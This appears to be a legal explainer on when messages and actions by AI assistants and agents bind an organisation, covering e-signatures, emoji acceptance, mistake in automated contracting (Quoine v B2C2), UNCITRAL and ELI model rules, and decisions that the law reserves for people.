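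Judge Pearce found that the solicitor's name was there with "authenticating intent", meaning an intention to connect him with the contents of the email. Someone had deliberately set up the footer, the solicitor knew about it, and he had typed "Many thanks" just above where it would appear. The buyers also could not tell whether he had typed his name or Outlook had added it. The judge ordered Rees to complete the sale.

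His ruling is narrow. Rees had told her solicitor to accept the £175,000, and by the trial she had conceded that the two sides intended to make a binding agreement. The footer supplied a missing formality for a deal she had chosen to make. As Stewart and Gallagher note, a county court judgment does not bind other courts.

The Court of Appeal for Saskatchewan considered the same problem in *Achter Land & Cattle Ltd. v. South West Terminal Ltd* (2024). After a phone call in March 2021, a grain buyer texted a farmer, Chris Achter, a photograph of the front page of a contract for 87 tonnes of flax and asked him to confirm it. Achter replied with a thumbs-up emoji. His crop then failed, and by the end of November the price had risen from 17 to 41 Canadian dollars a bushel. The buyer sued for the difference and won $82,200.21.

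Achter said he had meant the thumbs-up only to confirm that he had received the contract. The court instead considered how his reply would appear to a reasonable person in the buyer's position who knew the background. On three occasions in 2020, Achter had answered almost identical requests with "Looks good", "Ok" and "Yup", and his company had fulfilled each contract. His thumbs-up therefore looked like another acceptance. The court added that a thumbs-up does not always mean agreement, so the same emoji sent to a stranger might not have created a contract.

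All three appeal judges found a contract, but they split two to one on whether the emoji was also the signature that Saskatchewan's sale of goods law required here. The dissenting judge saw too little basis for treating the emoji as a sign that Achter intended to be bound. The Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear a further appeal in July 2025 (*Achter Land & Cattle Ltd. v. South West Terminal Ltd*, 2025). The refusal leaves the Saskatchewan ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning.

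*Jaevee Homes Limited v Steve Fincham* (2025), a case in England's Technology and Construction Court, concerned the demolition of an old nightclub in Norwich and involved no dispute over a signature. The contractor had quoted for the work and lowered his price to £248,000. On 17 May 2023 he asked the developer's chief executive over WhatsApp whether the job was his, and the chief executive answered "Yes". Nine days later, the developer emailed its standard subcontract, which had detailed rules on payment.

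The judge held that the parties had already made their contract on WhatsApp. They had agreed the work, the price and, in outline, when the contractor would be paid. They had not agreed how long the work would take, but in that case the law requires completion within a reasonable time. The developer therefore could not rely on the payment rules in its subcontract, under which the contractor's invoices would have been invalid. Forsters' *TXT 1800 BUILD?* reports that three of his four invoices counted as valid applications for payment.

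An exchange of messages does not always create a contract. Irwin Mitchell's *WhatsApp messages can be valid contracts* describes another English case in which the judge gave WhatsApp messages the same weight as email but found no contract, because the parties were still negotiating terms.

### An assistant that answers a manager's email

Suppose the furniture maker's head of purchasing lets an AI assistant handle routine email in her name. She has discussed buying 30 tonnes of oak by phone with a supplier, who then emails to ask her to confirm the quantity, price and delivery date. She wants the legal team to look at his terms first. But she is in a meeting, and the assistant, which was told to acknowledge messages promptly, replies "Looks good, many thanks" above her usual footer.

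The supplier has a strong argument that this is an acceptance. Under *Achter*, a court looks at what he could reasonably understand, so her plan to consult the legal team does not count if he did not know about it. His case is stronger if she has confirmed earlier orders in the same words. The detail missing from his terms may not matter either, since the developer in *Jaevee* was bound before it sent its standard form.

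*Neocleous* is a less exact match if the transaction needs a signature. The solicitor wrote his own email, and his typed "Many thanks" was evidence that he was relying on the footer to sign it. That evidence is missing when software writes the thanks. However, Judge Pearce also reasoned that a person can decide once, through a general rule, to put her name on every message, and that recipients cannot tell how the name got there. The head of purchasing made such a decision when she let the assistant use her footer. A court would probably extend the reasoning to her, though she could fairly reply that, unlike the solicitor, she did not know what she was signing.

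A line saying that an AI assistant wrote the message would help her, because the supplier would know that perhaps nobody at the company had read his email. The line would help much less if the company had honoured the last ten confirmations that carried it. Changing what the assistant writes is safer. A reply saying that she has received the email and will answer by Thursday gives the supplier very little to treat as acceptance, unlike "Looks good", a friendly phrase that software may produce when nobody has thought about its legal effect.

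### Admissions, waivers, notices and extra time

The assistant can also change the company's position under contracts that it already has.

An admission is a statement against the company's own interest. Air Canada's employee made one by conceding that the chatbot's words were misleading. An assistant may also make one if it apologises to a customer because "our table was faulty" before anyone has inspected the table. Under England's Limitation Act 1980, a signed written acknowledgement of a debt restarts the period for suing over it, unless that period has already run out. If an assistant writes "we know we still owe you this" to an old creditor, and a court treats the message's footer as a signature, the creditor could gain several more years to sue.

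A waiver gives up a right, or at least stops the company from enforcing it for a while. If timber arrives two weeks late and the assistant tells the supplier that this is no problem, the company may struggle to cancel or claim compensation for the delay. Similarly, a reply that the end of the month is fine can extend a deadline, and the company may lose the daily payments that the contract imposed for lateness. Many contracts require changes to be in writing and signed. This is a useful defence against a remark on the phone, but a weaker one against an assistant's emails, because they are in writing and usually end with a name, which could count as a signature.

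A notice ends a contract or triggers a step in it. A message from the assistant telling the warehouse-software supplier that the company won't be continuing next year may end the contract if it is clear enough and follows the contract's rules on giving notice. If the company had no right to end the contract at that point, the supplier might treat the message as a refusal to perform and claim damages. The invoices in *Jaevee* show that a document that looks like everyday paperwork can count as a formal step.

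### Disclaimers and "subject to contract"

A company might try to avoid these results with a notice that its chatbot can make mistakes. *Moffatt* suggests that a general warning would give it little protection. Air Canada had published the correct rule one click away from the chatbot's wrong answer, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. A warning to verify everything would require the same checking and defeat much of the purpose of having a chatbot. However, Rivers was not ruling on a disclaimer, and a clear one could affect whether a customer's reliance was reasonable.

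Specific wording is more likely to work because it tells customers what the chatbot has no power to do, and they can easily act on it. If the British shop had stated beside the chat window that the chatbot could not change prices and that only the checkout price applied, its customer would have had even less reason to believe in the 80% discount. Such a notice might not protect a business from the consequences of giving wrong information about its own products, because consumer law in many countries restricts terms that exclude liability for misleading statements. Business Law Today recommends that companies warn consumers about a tool's limitations and also train it to give accurate results.

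In dealings between businesses, English lawyers use the phrase "subject to contract" to show that nobody is bound until the parties sign a formal agreement. In *DAZN Limited v Coupang Corp* (2025), the Court of Appeal held that the parties had made a binding agreement by email. Mondaq's *Court of Appeal finds binding contract concluded by exchange of emails* explains that parties can be bound even if they expect a formal document to follow and have not settled every term. Stevens & Bolton add that nobody in the case had used "subject to contract" wording, and that saying the lawyers will draft the agreement does not rule out a binding deal.

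The timing of a reservation matters as much as its wording. The solicitors in *Neocleous* headed their emails "subject to contract" only from 16 March, four days after they had exchanged the emails that made the deal. In *Jaevee*, nothing in the WhatsApp messages made the job conditional on the developer's standard terms. A line imposing that condition before the chief executive's "Yes" might have changed the result.

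The furniture maker could therefore put "subject to contract" in the assistant's footer, so that it appears on every message from the first. If an automatic footer can sign an email, an automatic condition in it should count too. The company would then find it harder to hold suppliers to anything that they and the assistant had apparently agreed by email. The parties can also abandon the condition by their conduct. In *RTS Flexible Systems v Molkerei Alois Müller* (2010), the UK Supreme Court found a binding contract although the draft terms required signatures that the parties never exchanged, because they had gone ahead with substantial work. If the oak arrives and the company starts making tables from it, the footer may offer very little protection.

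The phrase also does not protect against liability that arises without a new contract. It would not have helped Air Canada, whose chatbot was giving information, and it does not make an admission confidential. English lawyers use "without prejudice" for that purpose, which generally keeps genuine settlement discussions out of evidence. If an assistant adds those words to an ordinary apology, they probably have no effect, because there is no settlement discussion to protect.

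## When the organisation can escape what its system agreed

A company whose AI agent orders too much oak is usually bound by the order. UNCITRAL's guide to its model law on automated contracting starts from the principle that a business using an automated system in its trade bears the risk of what the system produces. This makes sense because the supplier did not choose the system and cannot inspect it, so the supplier should not have to pay for its errors.

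A company can still escape a contract if the other side agrees to cancel it. It can also escape one that someone obtained from it by fraud, whether an employee or a system agreed to it. But in most AI errors, the system gets a price or quantity wrong without anyone being dishonest. The company then has to rely on the law of mistake or a special statutory rule, unless it has dealt with such errors in the contract.

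Suppose the furniture maker also sells through an AI agent, which quotes prices to hotels. The maker's dining table normally sells for $1,000. A hotel chain asks for 100 tables, the agent quotes too low a price, and the chain's buyer accepts.

### Unilateral mistake

A unilateral mistake is one that only one side makes. If the agent quotes $50 a table, the furniture maker is mistaken about the price and the hotel is not. That alone does not release the furniture maker. The hotel saw only the quote, and nobody could rely on a quote if the sender could cancel it by proving that it privately meant something else. The mistake can release the furniture maker if the hotel's buyer knew the price was wrong, because she never believed the furniture maker was offering tables for $50.

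*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a Singapore Court of Appeal decision about trades between computer programs, sets out the rule in detail. At common law, a mistake makes a contract void if it concerns a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of it. Singapore's courts also have a more flexible power under equity, a body of judge-made rules that softens the common law. They can set a contract aside if the other side should have known of the mistake and also behaved unconscionably. The court noted that English courts probably lack this second power. American law can be more generous to the mistaken side. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a court may release that side if enforcement would be unconscionable, even if the other side had no reason to know of the mistake.

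Actual knowledge is easier to prove because a judge may infer it from what a reasonable person would have noticed. A buyer who deliberately ignores an obvious mistake also counts as knowing about it. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), the sellers quoted a price per pound for hare skins, although the trade and the earlier negotiations had priced them by the piece. The court held that the buyer could not reasonably have thought the sellers meant this.

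The mistake must also concern a term of the contract, not just a party's reasons for agreeing to it. In *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus* (2008), an employee worked out a settlement for a ship's delay believing that unloading had finished on 13 October, when it had actually finished on 24 October. The other side's employee noticed and kept quiet, but the settlement still bound both companies because the date was not one of its terms.

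This distinction is hard to apply to AI agents. If the agent finds $1,000 in the price list and writes $50, the quote misstates the price, as in *Hartog*. If it calculates $600 from last year's timber costs, the quote correctly states the result of a bad calculation, which looks more like *Statoil*. The hotel receives the same kind of message either way, and the furniture maker may struggle to show which error occurred.

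### Quoine v. B2C2

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was by far the largest market-maker on it, meaning it kept the market active by constantly offering to buy and sell. Its program placed these offers using prices from other exchanges.

On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to the program. The program lost its price feed and stopped placing new offers to trade the cryptocurrency ether for another, bitcoin. Over the next six days, other traders used up most of the existing offers.

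Two customers had borrowed ether from Quoine. On 19 April, with so few offers left, the exchange's software calculated that they might be unable to repay their loans and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose director, Maxime Boonen, had designed its trading software. That software needed a price even when the exchange had no useful offers, so he had programmed a fallback of 10 bitcoin for one ether, compared with a market rate of about 0.04.

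Thirteen trades went through at about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether for more than 3,090 bitcoin. At the market rate, it would have received about 12. At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and reversed the payments. B2C2 sued, relying on a term in the exchange's user agreement that made filled orders irreversible.

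Quoine argued that the trades should be undone for mistake because the two customers had believed they were buying at close to the market price. Four of the five judges disagreed. In their view, the customers were not mistaken about any term of the trades. Both sides' programs had worked as designed, and the customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not fail.

The majority then asked whether B2C2 would have had the necessary knowledge if the mistake had been about a term. Nobody at B2C2 had known about the trades when they happened, so the judges looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input, so its output could be traced to his choices. The judges asked whether he had programmed the price knowing, or in circumstances where he should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever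 accept it, and whether he was acting to take advantage of such a mistake. They also counted anything he or whoever ran the program learned before the trades.

On the trial judge's findings, Boonen passed this test. He had thought trades at the fallback price were unlikely and had chosen that price mainly to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He learned of the breakdown only after the trades, so his email came too late to matter. Quoine had therefore broken its contract with B2C2, though the Singapore Court of Appeal overturned a separate finding of breach of trust.

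### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, agreed that the customers had made no mistake about a term, but he would have let Quoine cancel the trades under equity. He asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong. Boonen's email showed that he had seen this. Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them have not agreed to accept every result of an obvious malfunction.

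He objected that the majority's test requires almost impossible foresight, because Boonen would have had to know, long before the trades, that nobody would ever accept his price except by mistake. For a human trader, a court instead considers what the trader knew about the market when making the deal.

Quoine had proposed a similar comparison, in which the court would imagine the traders meeting on the floor of an exchange just before the deal. The majority called this artificial. The parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not bargained for a final chance to review the terms, so the court would not give them one.

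The majority's approach offers certainty. A trading firm may buy and resell within seconds, and cancelling the first trade can harm outsiders. B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Mance answered that equity can refuse to cancel a trade when doing so would harm outsiders, and nobody had argued that these sales should prevent cancellation. His result seems fairer here, since B2C2 would have lost only a windfall. His test is harder to apply when a price is merely surprising, because reasonable traders may disagree about whether anything went wrong.

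### When nobody programmed the answer

The majority limited its test to deterministic programs. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further, particularly for AI that could "be said to have a mind of its own".

Suppose the hotel chain also buys through an agent built on a language model, and the agent accepts the $50 price without anyone at the hotel seeing it. To escape the contract, the furniture maker must show that the hotel knew of the mistake. Under the majority's test, this would depend on what the agent's programmer knew, and several people might count as the programmer.

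The engineers who trained the model are poor candidates because they knew nothing about the hotel or its tables. A court that looked to their knowledge would never find what it needed, so any company could put a language model in charge of its buying and keep the benefit of every error, however obvious. Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, two academics whom the judges cited, had already warned that automated contracting might let a company escape the law of mistake in this way.

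The employee who wrote the hotel agent's instructions is a closer match for Boonen. An instruction to accept any quote below $900 is innocent, but one to accept mispriced goods at once, without asking the seller, is much like the deliberate exploitation the majority had in mind. The hotel's staff may also learn of pricing mistakes while the agent is running. If a manager sees that it has accepted three obviously wrong prices and leaves it on, hoping for more, the majority's reasoning should cover him too.

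The case is harder if the hotel's agent describes the price as a probable error in its working notes and then accepts it. Nobody at the hotel knew of the error, and UNCITRAL's guide treats automated systems as tools without minds, so on that view the note would not count as the hotel's knowledge. But it would be odd if the hotel could get $100,000 worth of tables for $5,000 because only its software had flagged the problem. A court might use the note as evidence that a reasonable person would have noticed the error. That would help the seller under equity, where it matters what the hotel should have known, but it would not by itself prove actual knowledge.

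Determinism is probably the wrong test. A language model with its random element switched off may give the same answer to the same message every time, but no programmer chose that answer. The majority could reason back from the trades to Boonen because he had picked the number 10. Tracing a language model's output back in the same way leads to general instructions and a large body of training data, neither of which shows what anyone thought about a $50 table.

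Using a language model may help the furniture maker. The majority found no mistake about price partly because the programs had done what they were supposed to do, and it said the parties were content to accept their programs' actions, at least within the programmed parameters. An agent that quotes $50 when it was told to use the price list has not followed its instructions. The furniture maker can therefore argue more convincingly than Quoine could that the price itself was a mistake.

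### Article 8 of the UN model law

UNCITRAL's drafters wrote a rule that does not depend on finding a programmer. Under article 8 of the model law, the other party cannot rely on a system's action if both of these conditions hold:

1. The party responsible for the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

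The first condition is objective, so the furniture maker's own surprise is not enough. A court considers what a company in its position could have expected when the agent sent the quote, given the kind of contract, the type of transaction and the parties' usual practice. During the drafting, participants described an unexpected action as one that would have led the party to refuse the contract, or insist on fundamentally different terms, if it had known about the action from the start.

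A hotel might object that everybody knows AI makes mistakes, so the company should have expected one. If that were enough, a company that used AI could hardly ever satisfy the first condition, although UNCITRAL designed the article mainly for such systems. The objection is much stronger if this agent had misquoted prices twice in the past month and the company had left it running.

The second condition protects people who rely on an error in good faith. To meet it, the company must show that the other party knew of the error or that a reasonable person would have noticed it. The company need not also prove unconscionable conduct, which equity in Singapore would require.

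Article 8 covers odd outputs from a system that is working as designed, as well as programming faults, transmission errors and interference by outsiders. The company can use it to deny that a contract exists, or that one unexpected term is part of it. The ordinary law of mistake still applies alongside Article 8, which the parties can agree to exclude.

Article 8 is optional and appears in square brackets in the model law. The drafters assumed that countries could deal with unexpected outputs under their existing law. Some feared that a special rule would interfere with basic national principles and established trade practice, while others thought that some countries would find one useful. A country can therefore adopt the model law without article 8, so a company cannot assume that the article applies wherever the model law does.

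It also leaves part of the disagreement in *Quoine* unresolved. Quoine's customers could not reasonably have expected to pay 250 times the market rate, so the first condition looks easy to meet. But the article does not state when the other side must have known. Nobody at B2C2 was watching when the trades happened, but Boonen recognised the problem the next morning. A court would have to decide which moment counts, and whether the "irreversible" term excluded the article anyway.

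### One wrong price at three sizes

The result for the furniture maker depends heavily on how wrong the price is.

At $950 a table, 5% below the market, the company loses $5,000 on the order. It could reasonably expect a sales agent to give a small discount on 100 tables, even if it had told this agent not to. The hotel's buyer sees an ordinary price for a large order. Neither condition of article 8 holds, and the company cannot rely on the law of mistake either, because the buyer had no reason to suspect an error.

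At $50 a table, 95% below the normal price, the company loses $95,000. No furniture maker sells undamaged tables at that discount, and a professional buyer knows this. Both conditions are therefore met unless something unusual explains the price, such as a publicity stunt or a batch of damaged stock. The company should also have a good case under the common law, because a judge could infer that the buyer knew the price was a mistake.

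The difficult case is a price of $600, which is 40% below the market and would lose the company $40,000. Whether the company could have expected this price depends on its history. If it sold discontinued tables at 35% off last spring, it can hardly call the price unforeseeable. The buyer's knowledge depends on what she had seen. If she had paid $1,000 for the same table in January and nobody had mentioned a sale, she arguably should have asked. If she was a new customer comparing quotes from several makers, she may have thought she had found a bargain.

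The choice of law matters most at this price. The company can succeed under article 8 by showing that the buyer should have realised, but under the common law it must persuade a judge that she did realise, and a 40% discount is weak evidence of that. An email telling a colleague to accept quickly before the seller notices would prove it, but the company may have to sue before it can see her emails.

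### Errors by people who deal with a system

American law has a special rule for errors in electronic transactions, but it mostly protects the person dealing with an organisation's system. The rule is section 10 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, which appears in state codes, for example as the West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error*. An individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can avoid the error's effect if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must also tell the other side promptly once she learns of the error, follow reasonable instructions about returning what she received, and not have used or benefited from it.

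Suppose a café owner types 100 instead of 10 when she orders chairs from the furniture maker's agent. If the agent repeats the order and asks her to confirm it, she has a chance to correct the number. If it places the order at once, she can probably get out of it. The furniture maker cannot remove this right in its terms of sale, because the D.C. Code (2001), like the uniform text, does not let the parties vary it by agreement. It can easily prevent the problem by adding a confirmation step.

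The furniture maker cannot use the same right when its own agent quotes $50, because no individual made that error in dealing with another person's agent. The café owner might lose the right too if her own AI assistant placed the order and wrote 100, because the error would be the assistant's and the statute covers errors "made by the individual".

Another rule in section 10 can help companies. If the parties agreed to use a security procedure to detect errors and only one of them followed it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too. The rule applies to errors "in a transmission between parties". It clearly covers an order that is garbled on the way to the supplier, but less clearly covers an agent's misreading of a pack size before it sends anything. Under section 10, the parties' contract and other law, including the law of mistake,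 govern errors outside these rules.

### Agreeing on unexpected outcomes beforehand

Parties who deal with each other regularly can decide in their contract what happens when a system does something unexpected. Quoine had tried to do this with a statement on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The judges held that the statement was not part of the user agreement, because Quoine had posted it among general warnings about risk without telling users that their terms had changed. They added that it would not have covered these trades anyway, since it dealt with prices that the exchange's system had miscalculated, and B2C2's price was the one Boonen had programmed.

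Companies that trade internationally have another reason to agree in advance how to treat an AI's unexpected declarations. Kern notes in *From Code to Consent* that two countries may both accept contracts made by AI, yet one may regard such declarations as invalid while the other holds the company to them.

The European Law Institute, which drafts proposals for legal reform, is preparing model terms with UNCITRAL. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft dated 28 May 2026, which the institute has not yet approved. Two businesses could put the terms in a framework agreement that governs all their later orders, and an online marketplace could put them in its user terms.

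The draft offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome":

- an action outside the parameters or purposes that the contract sets for the system
- an action that the parties could not reasonably have expected in the particular case, given the kind of system and what the contract allows it to do
- an action that deviates from the parameters or objectives that the user set in accordance with the contract

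Suppose the furniture maker and the hotel chain agree that the sales agent may quote between $800 and $1,300 for the table. If they define an unexpected outcome as one outside the contract's parameters, $950 is expected, while $600 and $50 are unexpected. Both sides can check this quickly. If they use reasonable expectations instead, they can again argue about whether $600 was unexpected.

A definition based on the user's settings is risky for the hotel. If the furniture maker had set its agent a minimum price of $970, it could try to escape a sale at $950 because of a setting the hotel never saw. The hotel could reply that another draft term requires each side's settings to match the parameters in the contract, and that a hidden minimum of $970 does not match a range starting at $800. Writing the minimum price into the contract would be safer.

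None of the three definitions requires the hotel to have known about the error, a large departure from the law of mistake and article 8. A buyer who honestly believed $600 was a clearance price could still lose her tables. The hotel might accept this risk if the same term protects it when its own agent makes an error, but a customer that always buys in person gets little in return.

The parties can also limit which systems count as "eligible" for these rules. They can list approved systems, set technical or functional requirements, or allow any suitable system. A list that names a particular version of a model may be out of date within weeks, because vendors update their products often. The draft has three options for what happens if a party uses a system that is not eligible. The contract's rules may not apply to the system's actions, or using it may be a breach. Under the strictest option,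 the user must honour what the system did and compensate the other side for any loss, and may also lose the right to plead an unexpected outcome. A furniture maker that let its vendor replace the approved agent overnight could then have to supply tables at $50 each, unless the ordinary law of mistake released it.

### Four options on who is bound

All four options in the draft start from the rule that the legal effects of a system's action fall on the party using it. They differ in what happens when the action is unexpected.

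Option A releases the user from an unexpected outcome without requiring notice. Option B lets the user object to an action it could not reasonably have expected, but the user must promptly notify the other party, and both parties then decide whether to release the user. Under option C, the user is not bound by an unexpected outcome but must promptly give notice that it rejects the action, or may promptly give notice that it accepts it. Option D also requires prompt notice of rejection, and the user can no longer escape the outcome if it gives notice late or not at all.

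The table shows the results for the furniture maker if the contract sets a price range of $800 to $1,300 and defines unexpected outcomes by that range. Option B has its own test of reasonable expectation, which the $600 price might not meet.

| Option | Quote of $950 | Quote of $600 or $50, with prompt notice | Quote of $600 or $50, with late notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Binds the company | Does not bind | Does not bind |
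| B | Binds the company | Binds unless the hotel agrees to release the company | Binds, unless the hotel chooses to be generous |
| C | Binds the company | Does not bind, unless the company accepts it | Unclear |
| D | Binds the company | Does not bind | Binds |

Option B mainly gives the company a procedure for raising the problem early, which may be enough between businesses that want to keep trading. The hotel can still refuse to release the company, even at $50, and the company would then have to argue mistake under the ordinary law.

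Option C gives the furniture maker a choice that the hotel does not have. When the company discovers the $600 price, it can keep the sale if it has too many tables in stock or reject it if demand has risen. The duty to give prompt notice limits how long it can wait and watch the market, but Option C does not specify what happens if the company gives no notice. The wording suggests that the action still does not bind the company, though the hotel could perhaps claim compensation for the missing notice.

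Option D settles that point in the hotel's favour, and the result can depend entirely on when the company finds the error. Suppose the agent agrees to the $600 price on 3 March. If an automatic alert reaches a manager that afternoon, she can notify the hotel the next morning and the company loses nothing. If a lawyer finds the quote in a monthly sample on 31 March, the company will probably have to deliver the tables for $40,000 less than they are worth. By then the hotel may have got rid of its old tables, which would give it a fair reason to want the deal to stand.

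Option A would still release the company on 31 March, which suits a business that checks its agent's work only once a month. But the hotel could not safely rely on any unusually good price, and its buyer would have to query each one herself. A hotel with any bargaining power should therefore prefer option D.

Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner do not define "prompt" in the draft or say when the time starts. If it starts when the company discovers the error, a company that rarely checks its agent's quotes loses nothing by finding errors late. If it starts when the agent sends the quote, the company must be able to find errors within days. The parties would do better to agree on a fixed period, such as two working days from the quote, but the furniture maker should not agree to that period unless one of its staff checks unusual prices every day.

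## Decisions that the law keeps for people

A reserved decision is one that the law, professional rules or the organisation's own constitution requires a person to make, often a particular person such as a director or a client. The furniture maker may let an AI system buy oak or quote for tables if it accepts the risk of errors, but it may not let the system make a reserved decision. The system may usually still prepare the material for that decision and recommend an answer.

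The rules that keep decisions for people come from four bodies of law and professional regulation. Company law keeps some acts for the board and some certifications for named officers. Professional rules divide other choices between client and lawyer. Data-protection and employment laws protect individuals from decisions that a machine makes alone, and public law controls how officials use their statutory powers. The rules differ on how much a person must do before a decision counts as hers, and on what happens if she does too little.

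### Boards and officers

An AI system cannot be a director of a company incorporated in Delaware, as many large American companies are, because state law requires every director to be a human being. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one human director. Some decisions also require a board vote. For example, a Delaware company cannot merge with another until its board has passed a resolution approving the merger agreement. In the UK, the board must approve the annual accounts and a director must sign them. A company's constitution can require board votes on other decisions, such as any loan above $1 million.

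An AI system can compare three merger offers and draft the resolution. If the directors adopt its recommendation without reading the offers, the resolution is probably valid because they voted on it, but they may have breached their duty to inform themselves. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. An AI system's report does not clearly fit that wording, so it is safer for the head of finance to check the analysis and present it as her own.

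Certifications are even harder to delegate to an AI system. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of an American public company must each certify, for every annual and quarterly report, that they have reviewed it and that, to their knowledge, it contains no materially false statement. An officer who wilfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison. The officers must certify what they themselves know, even though software may well check the figures more thoroughly than they could.

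### Clients and their lawyers

Most American states base their rules for lawyers on the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA). Rule 1.2 requires a lawyer to follow the client's decision on whether to settle a case. A lawyer who thinks $30,000 is a good offer can recommend it but cannot accept it without the client's permission, and neither can an AI system working for her. The client may give that permission in advance. The furniture maker could tell its lawyers to settle any claim for a damaged delivery below $2,000, and an AI system could then apply that instruction. Rule 1.2 allows this because the company itself has chosen to settle small claims by formula.

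Under the ABA's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, a lawyer may not rely on generative AI alone to advise clients, negotiate their claims or do other work that calls for her own judgement. But she need not check everything a tool produces, because the right amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. If she has tested it on some of a client's contracts and found its summaries accurate, she may not need to read the rest.

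California has since put a similar limit into a statute, which its governor signed on 30 September 2026. Under the text on GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) page, an attorney "shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence". Attorneys who use AI must take reasonable steps to verify its output, and must tell the court if they used it for a document they submit. The new section does not define the practice of law, so a company lawyer who lets an agent negotiate an indemnity clause may be delegating legal practice. The section does not apply to a buyer who lets the same agent accept the same clause, because she is not an attorney. The wording therefore seems to allow the furniture maker to avoid the rule by moving the agent from the legal team to the purchasing department, which would be an odd result.

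The California statute also bars arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI. Reed Smith (2026) concluded from an earlier version of the bill that arbitrations based in California could not use the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator. The final text keeps the ban, so a company whose contracts provide for that arbitrator should probably not base its arbitrations in California.

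In England, only authorised people, such as solicitors, may conduct litigation, which includes issuing and defending claims. A law firm's head of commercial litigation, who had no practising certificate, issued a claim for unpaid fees. The High Court held that unauthorised staff could not conduct litigation even under a solicitor's supervision. The Court of Appeal reversed this on 31 March 2026, as Mondaq's *Court Of Appeal Overturns Ruling In CILEX And Others v Mazur* reports. A solicitor who keeps responsibility for the work and arranges proper supervision is conducting the litigation, even if someone else performs the tasks.

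According to Solicitors Journal's *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys*, a solicitor may need to approve each step of complex or high-risk work in advance, while periodic sampling may be enough for routine work such as standard debt claims. The court rejected the Law Society's argument that every step needs prior approval. The case concerned unqualified people, but its main principle could also cover software because it depends on who keeps responsibility. However, the court also relied on solicitors' long history of delegating to clerks. Delegation to software has no comparable history, so a later court could refuse to extend the ruling.

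### Garfield AI

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, announced that it had for the first time authorised a law firm that provides services purely through AI. The firm, Garfield.Law, helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, a user uploads an unpaid invoice and can then pay £2 for a polite reminder or £7.50 for a formal letter before action. The system can also issue a claim and prepare the case for trial.

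The SRA set out the terms on which it was satisfied:

- **Client approval:** Garfield takes a step only if the client has approved it.
- **Excluded task:** The system cannot propose case law, because language models are prone to inventing it.
- **Checking:** The firm has processes to check the quality of the work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest, with closer oversight during the launch.
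- **Named solicitors:** Identified solicitors answer for the firm's standards, for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong.

Client approval leaves the decision to sue with the person who is owed the money. A plumber chasing an invoice can confirm the facts but probably cannot tell whether a claim form is legally sound, so the legal quality of the documents depends on the solicitors. Garfield's founder, Philip Young, told Legal Futures that he was monitoring every document the system generated during the launch, and planned to move to risk-based sampling once he was confident in them. In its ruling on unqualified staff, the Court of Appeal later accepted much the same arrangement for routine debt claims.

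Another limit, on advising about the merits of a case, is harder to apply. The Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm* reports that Garfield's website rules out such advice, but Legal Futures describes a system that checks whether a claim is too late and advises users whether they have a claim. A user who is told that their claim is a year out of time has, in effect, received advice on its merits.

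In 2026 Garfield had its first contested trial. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance HR consultant, claimed £7,000 in unpaid fees from a hospitality business, which hired lawyers and made a counterclaim. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reports that she used Garfield to draft the claim, respond to the counterclaim, write four witness statements and prepare the trial documents. She did not want to present the case herself, so Garfield instructed a barrister, Dominic Li. He made the oral submissions and conducted the cross-examination at a three-hour hearing in Wandsworth County Court, according to Bar and Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial*. The judge awarded the full £7,000 and dismissed the counterclaim.

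The case is limited evidence of how well the system works. Slaughter and May note that the judgment is unreported, and the details of Garfield's work come from the firm. Li said the dispute was about whether there was an oral agreement and what its terms were, so the outcome may have depended largely on which witnesses the judge believed. Garfield drafted the witness statements, but a person questioned the witnesses.

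Civil courts in England and Wales may soon require people to say if they used AI to prepare witness statements or expert reports. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on those courts, recommended this in October 2026, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). People could still use AI to help with drafting, but the other side would know to ask how much of a statement was the witness's own account.

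### Automated decisions about individuals

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, so it has little effect on the furniture maker's choice of warehouse software. It matters if the company uses a system to decide whether a self-employed decorator may buy on credit. Article 22 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have a legal or similarly significant effect on an individual. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with that person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that this is a prohibition in principle, so a company must comply even if nobody complains.

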